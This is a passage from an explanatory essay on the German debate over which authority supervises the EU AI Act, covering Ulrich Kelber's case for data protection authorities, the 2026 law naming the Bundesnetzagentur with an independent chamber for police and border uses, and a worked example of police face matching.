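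The federal government has meanwhile returned to the idea of searching the internet, with new bills that would allow the BKA and the Federal Police to compare biometric data with material found online. The bills were still drafts in April 2026, when two civil society organisations published their objections. AlgorithmWatch (2026), which studies the social effects of automated systems, pointed out that the searches would be secret and would affect everyone whose face or voice is accessible online. The pictures could come from a demonstration, a trade union rally or a religious service. It also noted that the Federal Constitutional Court had set high requirements for the mass scanning of number plates, which are much less sensitive than faces.

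GFF (2026) feared that the authorities would routinely have private companies abroad carry out the searches. Such a company may already hold the kind of database that the AI Act forbids building by indiscriminate scraping. In 2024, Kelber's successor, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, had warned against using one such company, the American firm Clearview, which the Dutch data protection authority had recently fined. GFF also objected that the drafts would let the police give their data to private companies to train AI.

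## Whether data protection authorities should supervise AI

When the police use face recognition software, someone has to check that they and their suppliers follow the AI Act. The Act lets each member state choose who does this. Kelber wanted Germany to choose the data protection authorities, and he offered his own office for the national role.

Supervising AI under the AI Act is different from enforcing the GDPR. *Nationale KI-Aufsicht* (Martini and Botta 2024), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, explains that the Act borrows heavily from product safety law. Makers of most high-risk systems check for themselves that a system meets the requirements before they sell it. Afterwards, a market surveillance authority can order the maker to fix the system or take it off the market, and it can impose fines. National authorities are also meant to encourage innovation, for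 example by running regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under supervision.

### Kelber's reasons

In the BfDI report for 2023, Kelber wrote that data protection authorities were well suited to supervise AI in many areas. His main reason was that many high-risk systems process personal data and many of the AI Act's requirements complement those of the GDPR. If a company uses software to rank job applicants, for instance, the AI Act requires human oversight and the GDPR requires a legal basis for processing the applications. An inspector would need much of the same paperwork to check both. However, software that controls a water supply can also be high-risk, and it may process no personal data.

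Kelber also argued that data protection authorities already had great expertise, because they had been supervising data protection in AI systems for years. This argument is convincing for questions about data, but less so for questions such as whether a product is accurate enough or secure against attack, which the authorities deal with less often.

Kelber expected that having one authority handle both laws would mean less work for companies and give citizens one place to send complaints and requests for information. He also pointed to other member states that planned to have their data protection authorities supervise AI, above all France with its CNIL. The French example is weak support for his case, because France has a single national authority and could combine the two jobs without first deciding how to divide them between a federation and its states.

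Kelber knew this was the difficult part in Germany. He wrote that supervision of such an important subject should not be fragmented, and offered his office as the national authority partly because it had experience working with other German and EU authorities. He did not say how much he would leave to the states. He sensibly asked lawmakers to settle the structure soon, so that the chosen authority could build up its resources before the Act applied, but Germany did not follow this advice.

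### Support from the other data protection authorities

In May 2024 the DSK published a position paper that also favoured having data protection authorities supervise AI. The DSK wanted to share market surveillance between the BfDI and the state authorities, whereas Kelber had proposed his own office as the national authority.

If the BfDI supervised AI in all private companies, a software company in Munich would deal with the BfDI about the AI Act and with the Bavarian authority about the GDPR. If the Bavarian authority did both, the company would have one contact, but a competitor in Hamburg would answer to a different authority that might interpret the AI Act differently. Kelber had promised a single contact and no splintering of supervision, which were hard to combine under Germany's existing division of data protection supervision.

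The European authorities' joint opinion of 2021, which called for the bans on facial recognition, also proposed that data protection authorities supervise the AI Act. The authorities repeated this on 16 July 2024, shortly after Kelber had left office, in the EDPB's *Erklärung 3/2024 zur Rolle der Datenschutzbehörden* (2024). Its arguments about expertise and a single point of contact closely resemble Kelber's, but it puts more weight than he did on independence, which the AI Act requires of its supervisors and which data protection authorities already have. It also notes that the EU chose a data protection authority, the EDPS, to supervise AI in its own institutions.

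The EDPB admitted that the new work would require more money and staff. It also pointed out that the AI Act sets out no clear coordination between the data protection authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. No national decision could close this gap. Even if Kelber's office had become the national AI authority, it would not have been in charge of enforcing the Act's rules for these models.

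### The special rule for police, borders, courts and elections

Member states are free to choose most of their market surveillance authorities, but Article 74(8) of the AI Act restricts the choice in some of the most sensitive areas. It covers high-risk systems used in:

- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes, including elections.

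It also covers biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when authorities use them for these purposes. For all of these, a member state must name either a data protection authority or "any other authority designated pursuant to the same conditions" as those in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement.

The dispute is about that second option. Articles 41 to 44 describe how a country sets up the data protection authority that oversees its police. On a narrow reading, only an authority set up in that way qualifies, which would leave little room for anyone except data protection authorities. On a wider reading, which the German government relied on, any equally independent body qualifies. The EDPB recommended data protection authorities for these areas, but it too described the alternative as other authorities that meet the same independence requirements.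 That makes it difficult to argue that the Act reserved the job for data protection authorities.

### The case for another authority

Martini and Botta considered four existing federal authorities. They ruled out the Federal Cartel Office and the Federal Office for Information Security because ministries can give both of them instructions. That left the BfDI and the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The study rated the two as follows:

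| Criterion | BfDI | Bundesnetzagentur |
|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | Yes | Partly |
| Experience of encouraging innovation | Partly | Partly |
| Work that cuts across industries | Partly | Partly |
| Experience of product safety | No | Yes |
| Experience of approving outside inspection bodies | Yes | Yes |

On these criteria the BfDI and the Bundesnetzagentur are nearly equal. Martini and Botta nevertheless preferred the Bundesnetzagentur, partly because the BfDI supervises data protection in only a few kinds of private company. Putting it in charge of the AI Act would still leave most firms with two authorities. This is a good answer to Kelber's promise of a single contact, but it does not favour the Bundesnetzagentur, because a firm supervised by that agency also has to deal with a state data protection authority.

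Their other main concern was a conflict of interest. Data protection authorities exist to protect one fundamental right and might find it hard to pursue other aims, such as innovation. The Bundesnetzagentur has no such commitment and could set different priorities. The concern seems fair, given that German data protection authorities have a reputation for slowing innovation, as the study mentions. However, the AI Act aims both to protect fundamental rights and to encourage innovation. Any authority that enforces it has to balance the two, and one might equally worry that an economic regulator would give too little weight to rights.

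Business cared more about clear responsibilities than about which authority supervised AI. At a Bundestag hearing on 15 May 2024, Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association warned that fragmented supervision would mean longer procedures and unclear decisions. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), she asked for a clear boundary between the AI authority and other bodies, and for enough resources for whichever authority was chosen. Kelber could have agreed with most of this. Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, described the Act as primarily a product safety law, which favours a market regulator. But she added that the authority would also need to know about fundamental rights, because AI is not a product one takes off a supermarket shelf.

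The constitution limited every plan for a single authority. Martini and Botta concluded that the federation could centralise supervision of private companies, because it can legislate on economic matters. However, it could not put a federal authority in charge of AI used by state and local government without amending the constitution or signing a treaty with the states. This limit would have stopped Kelber's office from supervising the Frankfurt police, and it also stops the Bundesnetzagentur from doing so. Martini and Botta thought the state data protection authorities might be a good choice to supervise AI used by state and local government.

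### How Germany decided

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Germany missed the deadline. A draft law from September 2025 would give the Bundesnetzagentur the central role. The state data protection authorities protested, but the BfDI did not join them.

The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026. In *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, said the law would decide whether the AI Act became a project for innovation or bureaucracy. He pointed out that Germany already spread responsibilities widely across federal and state authorities. Kilian (2026), speaking for the association of German AI companies, welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur and wanted equally thorough supervision across the country.

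By March, Kelber's successor, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, had stopped asking for the supervisory role. In the BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), she accepted the basic structure and concentrated on how the authorities would work together. She objected to one of the government's reasons for its choice, the claim in the bill's explanatory notes that data protection authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation. She called this a problematic generalisation and replied that protecting fundamental rights is part of regulating AI, not opposed to it. She had a point about rights, but the Bertelsmann study had also found that her office lacked experience of product safety.

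Specht-Riemenschneider had a stronger legal argument for close cooperation. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between Meta and the Federal Cartel Office that an authority which has to examine data protection questions in its own work must coordinate with the responsible data protection authority. She wanted the law to specify how authorities should coordinate. She proposed that data protection authorities issue binding guidelines for market surveillance authorities to apply in simple cases, and that market surveillance authorities be required to consult them in complicated ones. She also wanted the law to confirm that data protection authorities interpret Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which lets developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias.

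The Greens put the binding guidelines and the clarification of Article 10(5) into a motion. The digital committee rejected the motion on 10 June 2026 with the votes of the conservatives, the SPD and the AfD, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The conservatives and Kelber's party, the SPD, then backed the government's bill with some amendments. The Greens and the AfD voted against it, and the Left abstained. The AfD complained that the bill spread responsibility over six federal and 16 state authorities, a version of Kelber's warning about splintering.

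Parliament passed the law on 11 June (Bundestag, 2026). According to Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026), the Bundesrat approved it in July after an attempt to send it to the mediation committee failed. It entered into force on 29 July, almost a year late.

### Who supervises what

The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that day that it was now the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact and the place for complaints. It is the default authority, but the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) contains a good many exceptions:

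| Use of AI | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Most private companies and federal bodies | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Products with their own safety rules, such as toys and medical devices | The authority already responsible for the product |
| Financial services of banks and insurers | Usually BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| High-risk systems covered by Article 74(8), outside state bodies | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
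| State and local public bodies | Authorities chosen under state law |
| Journalism and advertising by media companies | Mostly authorities chosen under state law |

The chamber is the government's way of meeting Article 74(8). Its members are the president and two vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. They decide by majority, may not take instructions from anyone and must report to the Bundestag every year. The Left doubted that the chamber was independent enough, since its members also run the rest of the agency. The digital ministry supervises part of the agency, so the president has to follow the ministry's instructions there but refuse them as a member of the chamber.

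The directive cited in Article 74(8) requires an authority to have its own staff, and its members to have suitable qualifications, particularly in data protection. The chamber uses the Bundesnetzagentur's staff, although they answer only to the chamber's members while working for it. The law does not require any of the three members to know about data protection. The chamber may still satisfy the wider reading of Article 74(8), but the BfDI would have met these conditions without any special arrangement.

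The rule for federal tax authorities is odder. If the Bundesnetzagentur believes one of them is breaking the AI Act in its tax work, it can act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case and supervises its own tax administration. Article 74(8) does not cover ordinary tax work, so this is a different legal problem, but it shows what Germany gave up by choosing an authority that is not independent in all its work.

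Data protection authorities keep all their powers under the GDPR, and the new law gives them a supporting role under the AI Act. Market surveillance authorities must involve them when a case affects their field, but the law does not specify exactly how, and their guidelines are not binding. In a regulatory sandbox, the data protection authority assesses whether a company may reuse personal data for its experiment. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can also demand the documentation for a high-risk system.

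The estimated costs reflect this division. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43 new posts, while the BfDI would need about €1 million more a year. It put the total annual cost to public authorities at about €49 million, with the states and municipalities paying about two thirds.

The government has to review the new structure within 18 months of the law taking effect, and again within three years. It must consult the data protection authorities both times.

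### One face-matching system, several authorities

Suppose the Federal Police want to search recordings from a railway station for a man suspected of a stabbing. They buy software that compares the faces in the footage with his photo. It wrongly picks out a commuter, and officers question her.

Once the delayed high-risk rules apply, the chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur can check whether the maker tested the software properly, whether the documentation is complete and whether officers can recognise and overrule a bad match. It cannot review whether the police were right to search for this man, because the law expressly excludes the conditions for individual searches from its work. That question is for the courts or whichever authority has to approve the search.

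The BfDI deals with the data, including whether the police had a legal basis for measuring the faces of everyone in the footage and when they will delete the results. These questions worried Kelber most, and they would have come to his office under either model. His successor can investigate them, but by her own account the authority lacks effective powers over the Federal Police.

The commuter can complain about the software to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must pass the complaint on to the BfDI if it also concerns data protection. For her, this comes fairly close to the single contact Kelber wanted. If the chamber finds a violation, it cannot fine the police, and it must let the interior ministry comment before it takes other action against them. It can skip this step in an emergency with other public bodies, but not with law enforcement.

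If the Frankfurt police used the same software, an authority chosen by Hesse would supervise their use of it under the AI Act, and Hesse's data protection commissioner would supervise how they handled the data. Article 74(8) allows Hesse to give both jobs to the commissioner. Kelber's plan would have given the BfDI both jobs for the Federal Police. The plan made most sense for federal bodies like this one, because the BfDI could have examined the software and the data together.
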